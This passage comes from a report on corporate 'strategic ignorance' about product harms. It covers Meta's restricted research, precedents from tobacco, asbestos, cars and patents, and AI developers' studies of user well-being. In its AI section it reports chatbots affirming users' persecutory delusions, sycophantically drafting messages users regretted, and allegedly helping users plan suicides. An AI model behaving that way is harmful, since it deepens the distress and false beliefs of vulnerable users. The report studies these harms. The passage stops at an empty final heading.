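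Meta may also have cut back its research to save money. In September 2022 it closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms in new products. Fortune (2022) reported that the company was trying to rein in costs after its first fall in revenue since going public. Budget cuts may have reduced the number of researchers from 2022 onwards, but they don't explain the lawyers' edits. The restrictions on sensitive research began in 2021, before revenue fell, and a company saves almost nothing by taking a question out of a survey it is running anyway.

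Some of the decline that people blame on Haugen's leak may also have started earlier. In late 2020, Facebook broke up a unit of roughly 300 people that worked on elections, according to Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Project Mercury also ended that year.

Meta also says the changes made its research better. This is partly plausible, because some of Meta's best-known findings came from small samples. Heath reported that managers told some researchers to separate what their data supported from their own opinions, which is good practice. But a company trying to fix weak studies would normally turn to statisticians and repeat the studies with larger samples. Savage says Meta relied on lawyers, who prohibited topics instead of helping researchers find the best approach. She also says that some approved research never took place.

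### Why users' ages are a special case

The strongest evidence that Meta avoided learning a particular fact concerns children under 13. Under the US children's privacy law, a service for the general public takes on duties towards these children once it has actual knowledge of their age. According to Savage, Meta must remove an underage account once it knows about it. Meta therefore takes on a legal duty and loses a user each time it discovers a child under 13.

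Arturo Béjar, the former safety engineer, told the Oakland jury that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). One of the six whistleblowers said under oath that he thought a lawyer was telling him to avoid data that could "implicate the company in future engagements with regulators". Meta called this inaccurate and said the lawyer was keeping him to his study's approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about users under 13. Sattizahn says a research director told him that better data on users' ages would probably force Meta to remove many accounts.

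Meta knew about the overall problem, since it had estimated in 2015 that more than 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram. But a company can estimate how many underage users it has without knowing which accounts are theirs, and this benefits the company if its legal duties depend on knowing that a particular user is a child.

This fits the theory well, but it involves a privacy law rather than failure to warn or punitive damages. It also doesn't separate legal motives from commercial ones. Meta would lose users by identifying these children, because the law requires it to act on what it knows.

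### What shrank

There is no public count of how many studies of harm to users Meta ran, or how many people worked on them, before and after 2021. Platformer wrote in August 2026 that Meta had "dramatically curtailed" internal research after the leak, but gave no figures. The counts of 50 researchers whom Meta moved in 2021 and 180 studies it approved from 2022 can't be compared because they cover different groups. The evidence is stronger for some kinds of cutback than for others.

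| Kind of cutback | Documents | Researchers' accounts | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer studies | Executives discussed disbanding teams in 2021 but kept them | Lawyers stopped some studies outright | It approved almost 180 studies in virtual reality alone |
| Narrower questions | Messages about lawyers' advice to remove or redesign research on teenagers | Lawyers removed questions about emotion and barred research with children under 13 | Lawyers advise, but research leaders decide |
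| Restricted circulation | Emails about controlling access, and posts about closing groups | Lawyers decided who could read reports | It confirmed changes to how staff share information |
| Less publication | Senior leaders slowed even the internal release of some research | Outsiders get only limited data | It still works with outside academics |

The documents are the most reliable of these sources, although the public knows some only through judges' or reporters' descriptions. The researchers' accounts come from sworn declarations, testimony and written answers to the Senate. Meta disputes these accounts, and no court has decided whether they are true. Whistleblower Aid claimed on the whistleblowers' behalf that Meta's top leaders ended Project Horton, but this is still an allegation.

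Meta has continued to publish research. Its studies of the 2020 US election with outside academics began to appear in July 2023, and Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the company had no power to restrict the findings. But Meta had agreed to that project before the leak, and keeping that agreement doesn't show that it would make the same one again.

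A newer programme is more restrictive. In January 2024 Meta announced that it would give outside researchers some Instagram data for studies of well-being through a nonprofit, the Center for Open Science. Sattizahn points out that the announcement came two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about child safety. The nonprofit chooses the studies, but Meta evaluates each request for data. The data leaves out the posts and messages that people see, so a researcher who finds that unhappy teenagers use Instagram more can't check what they saw.

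### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

Comparing Meta with other platforms could help separate the effects of the leak from those of the lawsuits. TikTok, Snap and YouTube have faced many of the same claims as Meta, but Haugen's files came from Meta alone. If lawsuits were the main reason for the changes, the other companies should have restricted their research as well, but if the main reason was the leak, Meta should have changed much more than the others.

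The public evidence isn't good enough to make that comparison. The school districts' allegations against the other platforms are less detailed than those against Meta, according to a Reuters report reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta's Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025). That may be because those companies did less research, as Zuckerberg believed in 2021, or because their research found less harm. The leak may also have helped lawyers know better what to ask Meta for.

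The other companies do study young users to some extent. The Verge notes that YouTube consults a committee of independent experts on teenagers' well-being and that Snap started a Digital Well-Being Index in 2022. The index is a survey about young people's lives online in general and does not focus on Snapchat. A company can publish such a survey every year and learn very little that a plaintiff could use against it.

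## What firms did in tobacco, asbestos, cars and patents

Social media companies have faced these lawsuits for only a few years, and many of their documents are still sealed. Tobacco, asbestos and car companies faced similar suits decades ago, and courts have since opened many of their files. The files contain clear examples of lawyers limiting research, but they more often show that companies hid what they knew than that they never found out. Patent law is a different comparison, because knowingly using someone else's invention can triple the damages a company owes.

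### The laboratory that Reynolds closed

In the late 1960s, scientists at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds exposed mice, rats and rabbits to smoke in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Joseph Bumgarner joined them in 1967 to find out whether smoking caused emphysema and which parts of the smoke were responsible. In December 1969, a Reynolds researcher mentioned at an industry meeting that rats exposed to up to 500 cigarettes had developed emphysema, according to a memo reproduced by Bergman and Zill in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. Three months later, Reynolds ordered Bumgarner and 25 colleagues to give their notebooks to the legal department, and then fired them.

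Bumgarner described this under oath in 1996, when Texas was suing the industry. He said he strongly suspected that Reynolds had fired them because "anything we were doing was subject to subpoena" (*Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results*, Los Angeles Times, 1996). But he was only voicing a suspicion, 26 years after the company dismissed him. A lawyer for Reynolds said that most of the laboratory's work had served other businesses, one of which the company had sold, and that the emphysema research had produced no major breakthrough.

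Documents from the time make Bumgarner's explanation more plausible. In 1969 Murray Senkus, a Reynolds scientist, told the legal department that he foresaw no difficulty in removing reports from the research files if this became "necessary for the successful defense of our present and future suits" (Los Angeles Times, *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files*, 1998). The memo's alternative was to have the authors rewrite sections that "appear objectionable" (Minnesota Daily). In 1970 David Hardy, a leading industry lawyer, warned another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson, about comments suggesting that its staff believed smoking was harmful (Taylor, *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*).

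These documents show that Reynolds's scientists and lawyers were discussing how research might affect lawsuits shortly before the company closed the laboratory. Legal risk was probably one of the reasons for the closure, although none of the documents explains why it happened.

### Lawyers in charge of tobacco research

Reynolds's own law firm gave a much fuller account of how the company treated research in a 104-page memo in 1985, based on company documents and interviews with staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*, Reynolds generally did not allow research on smoking and health in its own laboratories, and lawyers chose the outside projects it paid for. One lawyer told scientists to write "alleged" whenever they mentioned carcinogens.

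The restrictions also covered research that might have made cigarettes safer. In the mid-1970s a Reynolds scientist discovered how to remove carbon monoxide from smoke, but lawyers would not let him publish. He believed they feared that publication would force the company to switch to a safer but potentially very expensive process. A scientist named Mold, who had worked on a safer cigarette, testified that his superiors thought selling it would "seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Ben-Shahar likewise argued that recalls help past customers sue.

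Reynolds's general counsel, Charles Blixt, replied that hundreds of lawyers were suing the industry, so the company's lawyers naturally took an interest in these matters. That may be a fair defense of the lawyers' conduct, but it also supports the view that lawsuits influenced the research.

Tobacco is a better example of concealment than of strategic ignorance, because the companies wanted research but tried to keep the results from opponents. British American Tobacco's companies decided in 1962 to begin a secret research campaign, with a new laboratory at Harrogate in England and plans to use 6,000 mice, according to PBS. Reynolds had some research done in Germany and kept the results there. Philip Morris let two scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, study nicotine in its own laboratory before cancelling their work in 1984.

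This worked in court for decades. Smokers began suing in 1954, but none collected damages from a cigarette company until 2001. The companies' position had weakened by then, partly because their files had become public. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of medical journal articles based on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former tobacco executive. In one article, Hanauer, Bero and colleagues (1995) examined how Brown & Williamson's lawyers controlled the company's internal research to protect it from lawsuits.

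A Minnesota judge then ordered the industry to release thousands of documents it had claimed were privileged, under the same crime-fraud exception that a Washington judge later applied to Meta. Jurors in Minnesota saw the Senkus memo in April 1998. The state and the insurer Blue Cross sought $1.77 billion in damages, and the companies settled in May for about $6.6 billion. The restrictions on research were only part of the case, so nobody can say how much of the settlement they account for.

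Another judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years and had "suppressed research", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The companies' efforts to keep research from being used against them had become evidence of fraud.

But this came too late to have much effect on a decision made in 1970. If a company can earn 7 percent a year on its money, a $1 billion bill due in 28 years is equivalent to about $150 million today. The executives who closed the Reynolds laboratory could also expect to retire long before anyone asked them about it in court.

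### Asbestos companies and the studies they paid for

In 1936 Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and several other asbestos companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and could decide whether and how to publish them. The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported in 1943 that 9 of 11 mice that inhaled long asbestos fibres had developed lung tumours. He knew the experiment was flawed and wanted to do a better one, but he died in 1946. The companies reviewed a draft of the laboratory's report, and the version published in 1951 left out the cancer findings. The epidemiologist David Lilienfeld reconstructed these events in 1991 from documents disclosed in lawsuits.

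The Asbestos Textile Institute, a trade group, came closer to strategic ignorance in 1957, when it rejected a proposal to study cancer among asbestos workers. According to its minutes, some members feared the study would "stir up a hornet's nest" and put the industry under suspicion. They also doubted there was enough evidence of cancer to justify a study, which was circular because a study was a way to gather that evidence. The minutes don't mention lawsuits, but the companies had already faced them. In 1933 Johns-Manville had settled with 11 sick workers on condition that their lawyer bring no more cases.

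Evidence of what the companies had known began to reach juries in the late 1970s. In 1977 lawyers obtained letters in which the president of Raybestos-Manhattan had written, in 1935, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Clarence Borel's case had gone to trial in 1971 without those letters, and the jury had found none of the manufacturers grossly negligent. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp.* (1986), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld $240,000 in punitive damages against Johns-Manville, nearly three times the $86,000 that Fischer and his wife received in compensation. The two cases arose under different states' laws, but they suggest how much proof of actual knowledge can add to damages.

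Compensation was still the larger problem for the industry. When Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it faced about 16,500 lawsuits. The doctors who surveyed insulation workers in the 1960s did not need the companies' permission or data. The companies had controlled the release of Saranac's findings for decades, but this did not protect them once others could prove the harm.

### Ford's two documents

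The evidence in Grimshaw, the Pinto case, included a report that Ford managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended waiting until 1976, rather than 1974, to add a protective "flak suit" or bladder to fuel tanks. The part would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save Ford $20.9 million across all its models. The California Court of Appeal held that jurors could infer from the evidence that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

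The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, partly because the jury's figure was so far out of proportion to the compensation. Ford's profit in 1976 was $983 million, or $3.5 million about every 31 hours. The reduced award was also only a sixth of what the engineers expected the delay to save, so it would not have made delay unprofitable by itself. However, Ford also faced other lawsuits and recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978.

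Ford became notorious for a different document, a cost-benefit analysis that put a price on human life. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that the company had put off safety improvements for eight years because of it. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford compared a cost of $137.5 million with benefits of $49.6 million, valuing each death by burning at $200,000. But the analysis dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and Ford had prepared it because of a proposed federal regulation.

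According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of such lawsuits, the law professor Gary Schwartz found that Ford's cost-benefit analysis covered American cars in general, not the Pinto specifically. The analysis dates from 1973, the year after Richard Grimshaw was burned in a Pinto, so it can't have influenced that car's design. Ford's executives had a damaging record of putting off safety measures to save money, but the famous version of the story was partly wrong. Executives elsewhere may have concluded from it that they should never write down the value of a life.

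### Whether carmakers stopped analysing risk

The economist Viscusi argues that this is roughly what happened. He describes a series of trials in which lawyers showed jurors that a carmaker had compared the cost of a safety measure with its benefits. In two of the trials, the lawyers used a 1973 General Motors (GM) memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per GM car on the road.

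| Case | What the jury learned | Punitive damages | What happened to the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimshaw v. Ford | Ford would save money by delaying tank protection | $125 million | Judge cut it to $3.5 million |
| Stubblefield v. Ford | Ford would save money by delaying fuel-system changes | $8 million | Appeals court upheld it |
| Moseley v. GM | Ivey's calculation | $101 million | Appeals court reversed it |
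| Jimenez v. Chrysler | A stronger door latch cost 50 cents a vehicle | $250 million | Appeals court threw it out |
| Anderson v. GM | Ivey's calculation | $4.8 billion | Judge cut it to about $1.1 billion, and the case settled |

Only the smallest of these awards was left unchanged. The amounts companies finally had to pay would alarm a lawyer less than the headlines would, though a huge verdict can still damage a company's reputation and lead other plaintiffs to hold out for more money.

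According to Viscusi, all the major American carmakers did detailed analyses weighing costs against safety in the 1970s and 1980s, but he could find no recent ones. His main example is GM's faulty ignition switch, which could cut a car's power while it was moving and stop the airbags from working. GM commissioned a 315-page report on why it had taken so long to recall the cars, and Viscusi found no mention of any such analysis in it. GM had told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in their reports, and had discouraged comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

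The list of forbidden words is good evidence that GM worried about how its documents would look in court. It is weaker evidence that the company stopped analysing risks, because GM may have done analyses that nobody has made public. Viscusi himself says that the link between fear of lawsuits and GM's attitude to safety is not known.

If GM did avoid the analysis, it may have made a costly mistake. It estimated in 2007 that recalling the cars would cost $100 million. Viscusi valued preventing the 13 deaths GM later acknowledged at $118 million, using the Department of Transportation's figure of $9.1 million per death. The administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015, which would raise the total to $455 million. GM could not have known those totals in 2007, but a serious attempt to estimate them might have led to an earlier recall. Its recalls in 2014,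 which also covered other defects, cost $4.1 billion.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi had already tested whether jurors punish a company for analysing risk, in an experiment reported in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000). He recruited 489 adults eligible for jury service and gave groups of them different versions of a case about a car's electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 a car, but had not done so. The participants were told that the victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any and, if so, how much.

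In *Punitive Damages*, he described a follow-up with 206 people that tested two more versions. In one, an engineer had done an analysis that the company never used. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to safer doors and other improvements, and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
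|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis explained as part of wider safety work | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest dollar value on a life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to go well above it to send a message.

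These results support part of the argument that liability discourages analysis, since the median award against the company that did none was lower than against most of those that did. But 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it, so doing no analysis gave it little protection from having punitive damages awarded at all. The company also had some awareness of the risk, because participants were told that it "thought there might be some risk".

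We also can't learn much from the experiment about a company that finds a danger and removes it, because in every version the company left the car as it was until people died. Participants were also reacting to a company that had put a price on lives. A survey that finds teenagers skipping meals includes no such price, so jurors might react to it quite differently. The closest thing to a price in the invented app case is the email about losing 4 percent of daily use.

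In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted Viscusi's basic finding but questioned his explanation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. MacCoun pointed out that all the participants knew about the deaths, so hindsight could not explain why they treated the companies differently. Many people may think it is wrong to trade lives for money. If so, better instructions about probability would not change their minds.

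MacCoun also warned that simulations can show that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is in real trials. Viscusi's participants decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case, which could make the results worse. Viscusi and four colleagues found in a larger series of experiments that deliberation made awards both larger and more variable, according to *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of their book about the experiments. Exxon had paid for some of that wider body of research, and for that reason the US Supreme Court declined to rely on it in a 2008 case about punitive damages against the company.

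Viscusi proposes letting a company use a cost-benefit analysis in its defense while barring plaintiffs from introducing it. The protection would apply only if the analysis followed the government's methods and showed that the safety measure cost more than it was worth. This might bring back the calculations carmakers seem to have abandoned. It would do little for research on social media, because regulators have no standard value for a lost night's sleep or a month of anxiety.

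### Engineers who don't read patents

Companies have been most open about avoiding knowledge when it comes to patents. A judge can triple the damages for infringement, but normally does so only if the infringer acted wilfully, which generally requires knowing about the patent. At Federal Trade Commission hearings in 2002, some participants said they avoided reading their competitors' patents for this reason.

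Companies can admit to this because they have no general duty to search for other people's patents, and leaving a patent unread does not injure their customers. The practice does hurt inventors. It also hurts engineers, who may spend months solving a problem that someone has already solved and described.

Many researchers read patents anyway. The law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed about 200 nanotechnology researchers for a 2012 article, and 64 percent said they had read patents. Of those who read them for scientific reasons, 60 percent had found useful technical information. Her sample included academics, who have less reason to worry about triple damages, so the share who read patents may be lower in companies.

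An earlier survey of corporate laboratories, from 1994, found that patents were a more important source of information about rivals' research in Japan than in the United States. Japan does not triple damages, so the difference could mean that the penalty discouraged American engineers from reading patents. But Japanese engineers may have read more because the information was newer. Japan published patent applications after 18 months, while the United States then kept them secret until it granted the patent.

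In 2016 the US Supreme Court made it riskier for companies to know about patents they might be infringing, in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics*. Halo had written to Pulse about its patents in 2002. A Pulse engineer decided the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. Under the rule at the time, a company could usually avoid extra damages if its lawyers presented a reasonable defense, even one nobody had thought of until the trial. The court rejected that rule and told judges to consider what the company knew when it acted.

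In theory, the decision should have led companies to read fewer patents. Both surveys are too old to show whether it did. Justice Breyer tried to limit the effect by writing in a separate opinion that knowing about a patent, "and nothing more", should not be enough for extra damages.

Refusing to read patents doesn't fully protect a company either. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a company's alleged policy of not reviewing other people's patents could count as willful blindness, though other judges have found such a policy insufficient by itself. An inventor can also make a company aware of a patent by sending a letter that names it. A parent who writes to an app-maker about her daughter can't give the company equivalent knowledge of harm, because one complaint doesn't show how many other teenagers are affected or whether the product is the cause.

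### Who gets caught

Avoiding or hiding knowledge failed most clearly where other people could prove the harm, as they did with asbestos. Epidemiologists could also compare smokers with non-smokers without Reynolds's help, yet the tobacco companies avoided paying smokers for more than 40 years. Patent owners can study a rival's product themselves, so an engineer's ignorance of the patent may save the rival from triple damages but not from ordinary ones. Teenagers harmed by an app are in a weaker position than any of these plaintiffs, because the company holds much of the evidence about how they used it.

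The historical record probably makes avoiding research look less successful than it was. Historians know about Reynolds and Johns-Manville because the companies were sued, lost control of their files and had employees who wrote down their reasons. The European Environment Agency notes that lawsuits made the tobacco industry's documents public, but that outsiders have no comparable access to most other industries. Suppose 100 companies cancel a worrying study, and 10 of them leave memos saying they feared lawsuits. If all 10 later lose in court but only 20 of the other 90 do, avoiding the research has failed 30 percent of the time, but a historian who relied on the memos would think it had failed every time.

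Companies can also get rid of the evidence. In 1985, while Brown & Williamson was resisting demands for its documents, one of its lawyers advised a vice president to remove scientific reports from his files and called them "deadwood", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Historians know of this advice only because the memo survived. In the federal case that Kessler decided, 11 senior people at Philip Morris broke an order to preserve documents, the US Department of Justice reports. The court barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, which may be less than the missing documents would have cost it.

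Companies that found a danger early and fixed it are mostly missing from the record too, so most of the recorded cases involve companies that knew about a danger and did not fix it. These cases are a good guide to what happens to such companies in court, but they provide little evidence of how often a company gains by not looking.

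## Whether AI developers are avoiding research on their own models' harms

Companies that build AI chatbots could see what happened to Meta before most of the lawsuits against them had got very far. On March 29, 2026, four days after the Los Angeles verdict, the journalist Jonathan Vanian warned in a CNBC article, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that they might learn the wrong lesson from it. Eberly's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarises the argument that, although AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research, some executives may become less willing to support work that could reveal harm to users. Researchers quoted in the CNBC article worried that companies would concentrate on technical questions about their models and neglect the effects on people, especially children.

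Two days earlier, a lawyer had told Bloomberg Government that she expected companies to respond by making sure they understood their platforms. Both were predictions. By October, Olson (2026) was predicting in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that records of internal warnings and testing would shape verdicts against AI companies too. These companies may also be easier to sue than Meta, because legal experts doubt that Section 230 covers chatbots, which write their own answers.

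Eight months after the CNBC article, there is some evidence of what AI developers have done. It differs for user-harm research and model-behaviour research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious company study, came out a year before the verdicts. It was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or dependence, and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. The researchers also ran a trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days.

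Both parts linked very heavy use with less socialising and signs of emotional dependence. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. But the researchers assigned people to versions of ChatGPT and didn't set how many hours they used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group that stopped using it, so it couldn't show whether people would have been better off without ChatGPT.

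OpenAI published its best-known figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025. It estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the suicide figure represents about 1.2 million people a week and the psychosis or mania figure about 560,000.

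These estimates are rough, as OpenAI acknowledges, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the detector catches 90 percent of these users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 0.19 percent of all users, more than half of them wrongly. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since some people already in crisis would turn to any service available in the middle of the night.

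In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The study looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which would be roughly 5,000 conversations in the sample.

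Some of the details are as awkward for Anthropic as anything on Meta's slides. Claude confirmed some users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. It wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these more favorably than average. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why the rate had risen, though different people may have started sending feedback. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

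Either company's findings would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, and both companies published them voluntarily. OpenAI released its estimates two months after being sued by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest prediction, that a company facing lawsuits will stop researching harms or keep the results private. But all three studies came out before the Meta verdicts, so they can't show how developers reacted to those verdicts.

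### What OpenAI has measured since the verdicts

OpenAI has continued to publish on mental health. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) describes a set of realistic conversations for testing chatbots' answers, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts and made public. Other developers and critics can use it to check OpenAI's models as well as their own. It tests how a model responds to people in difficulty, but can't measure what happens to them afterwards.

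In October, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and that fewer than 2 percent talk to it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

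According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI said that over 80 percent of the teenagers with very long sessions had made at least one learning-related request. A teenager who asked one question about algebra and then spent three hours describing how much she hates her body would count toward that percentage, and none of the reported figures measures harm.

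On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers, using more than a dozen accounts it had created. When the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the parental controls can take hours to become fully active and that most of the testing might have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts long enough for the controls to take effect, and that none of those accounts had produced a timely alert.

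| Research | Main evidence | Whether it can show an effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, 2025 | 3 million chats, and 981 people followed for 28 days | Partly, but with no group that stopped using ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's crisis estimates, October 2025 | Weekly share of users with signs of distress | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | 1.5 million chats with Claude | Rarely, when users described what they had done |
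| MentalHealthBench, September 2026 | Quality of chatbots' answers | No |
| OpenAI's report on teenagers, October 2026 | Time spent and features used | No |

OpenAI's two publications since the verdicts partly fit the researchers' warning, because they deal with answers and usage, while the 2025 trial tracked people's loneliness over time. But two publications are too few to establish a trend, and such a trial takes longer to plan and run than a usage report. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also promised three years of support to the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. That support may lead to studies of how young people are affected.

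We also can't infer from OpenAI and Anthropic what other developers are doing. Google, Meta and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, have different users and legal concerns. Eberly writes that the public knows much less about how AI products affect people than about how companies test their models.

### What outside researchers can find without the logs

Researchers outside the companies have run the comparison that the OpenAI trial lacked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for a day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help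 with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT.

This experiment has much the same design as Meta's Project Mercury and the same weakness, since participants knew whether they had stopped. A difference in loneliness this large would occur by luck alone about 3 percent of the time, so the experiment is worth repeating. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, which makes the result more surprising and perhaps more relevant to ordinary users.

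Zhao and colleagues, who work at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, recruited people directly and asked them how they felt. Because outside researchers can run such studies, a developer gains less by declining to run them itself.

But an experiment of this size can detect only common effects. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a group of 625 would include about one such person, and the 981 people in OpenAI's trial would include one or two. To study the users in the most danger, researchers need records of millions of conversations, which the developers hold.

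### Flags, studies and lawsuits

By March 2026, OpenAI was facing more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm, and families had also sued Google and Character.AI, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*. Some plaintiffs claim that chatbots helped people plan their suicides, and others that long conversations drew users into delusions. As in the Los Angeles trial, they mostly blame design choices, such as making chatbots seem human. In October, The Wall Street Journal counted at least 13 suits involving one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

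Some plaintiffs have relied more on a company's automated warnings than on its research to show that it knew of a danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

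A flag is in one way stronger evidence than a survey, because it concerns the person who was harmed. Meta could learn from the survey of Instagram users that some girls felt worse about their bodies, but not which ones. However, a flag may be weaker evidence for punitive damages in California, because perhaps no officer or managing agent ever saw an automated score on one teenager's messages. The parents would have a stronger case if they could show that executives knew the system raised such flags and decided to let flagged conversations continue.

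The lawsuits over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a similar issue, because OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account beforehand. The company's knowledge came from monitoring accounts for abuse, not from studying how ChatGPT affects people, so cancelling its research on loneliness would not have changed this evidence. To avoid such evidence, OpenAI would have to stop looking for dangerous users, which would be much harder to defend to a jury or the public.

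Plaintiffs can also use public statements and older internal decisions. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026), a blog post, describes a Florida suit alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to warn users and sold ChatGPT as safe despite known risks. In the best-known case against Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose 14-year-old son had died alleged that Google had internally judged the underlying technology too dangerous to release. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed, including one that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI. She decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true, and the case settled before trial. But her ruling suggests that a company's private doubts about a chatbot can matter early in a lawsuit.

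OpenAI has voluntarily published some material that plaintiffs can use. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and said it had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The families of people who had such conversations can quote this, although an admission in August doesn't prove what OpenAI knew several months earlier.

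The October 2025 figures could also mislead a jury. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, which it had picked because they were likely to produce bad answers. The earlier version behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27 percent of them, and the new version in 92 percent. A lawyer could use the first figure to tell jurors that the earlier version had failed nearly three-quarters of people in a mental health crisis. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a technical report on the same update, OpenAI describes its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance in similar terms and warns that their error rates do not represent normal use. The "one in three teen girls" figure was taken out of context in much the same way.

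Publishing such figures lets OpenAI show that it acted. It reported that the updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses across several kinds of sensitive conversation. Digital Trends reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's policies about 99 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for an earlier one. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that a later model was much safer than GPT-4o. Someone harmed by GPT-4o could reply that OpenAI should have made these improvements sooner.

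### What happened after developers disclosed incidents

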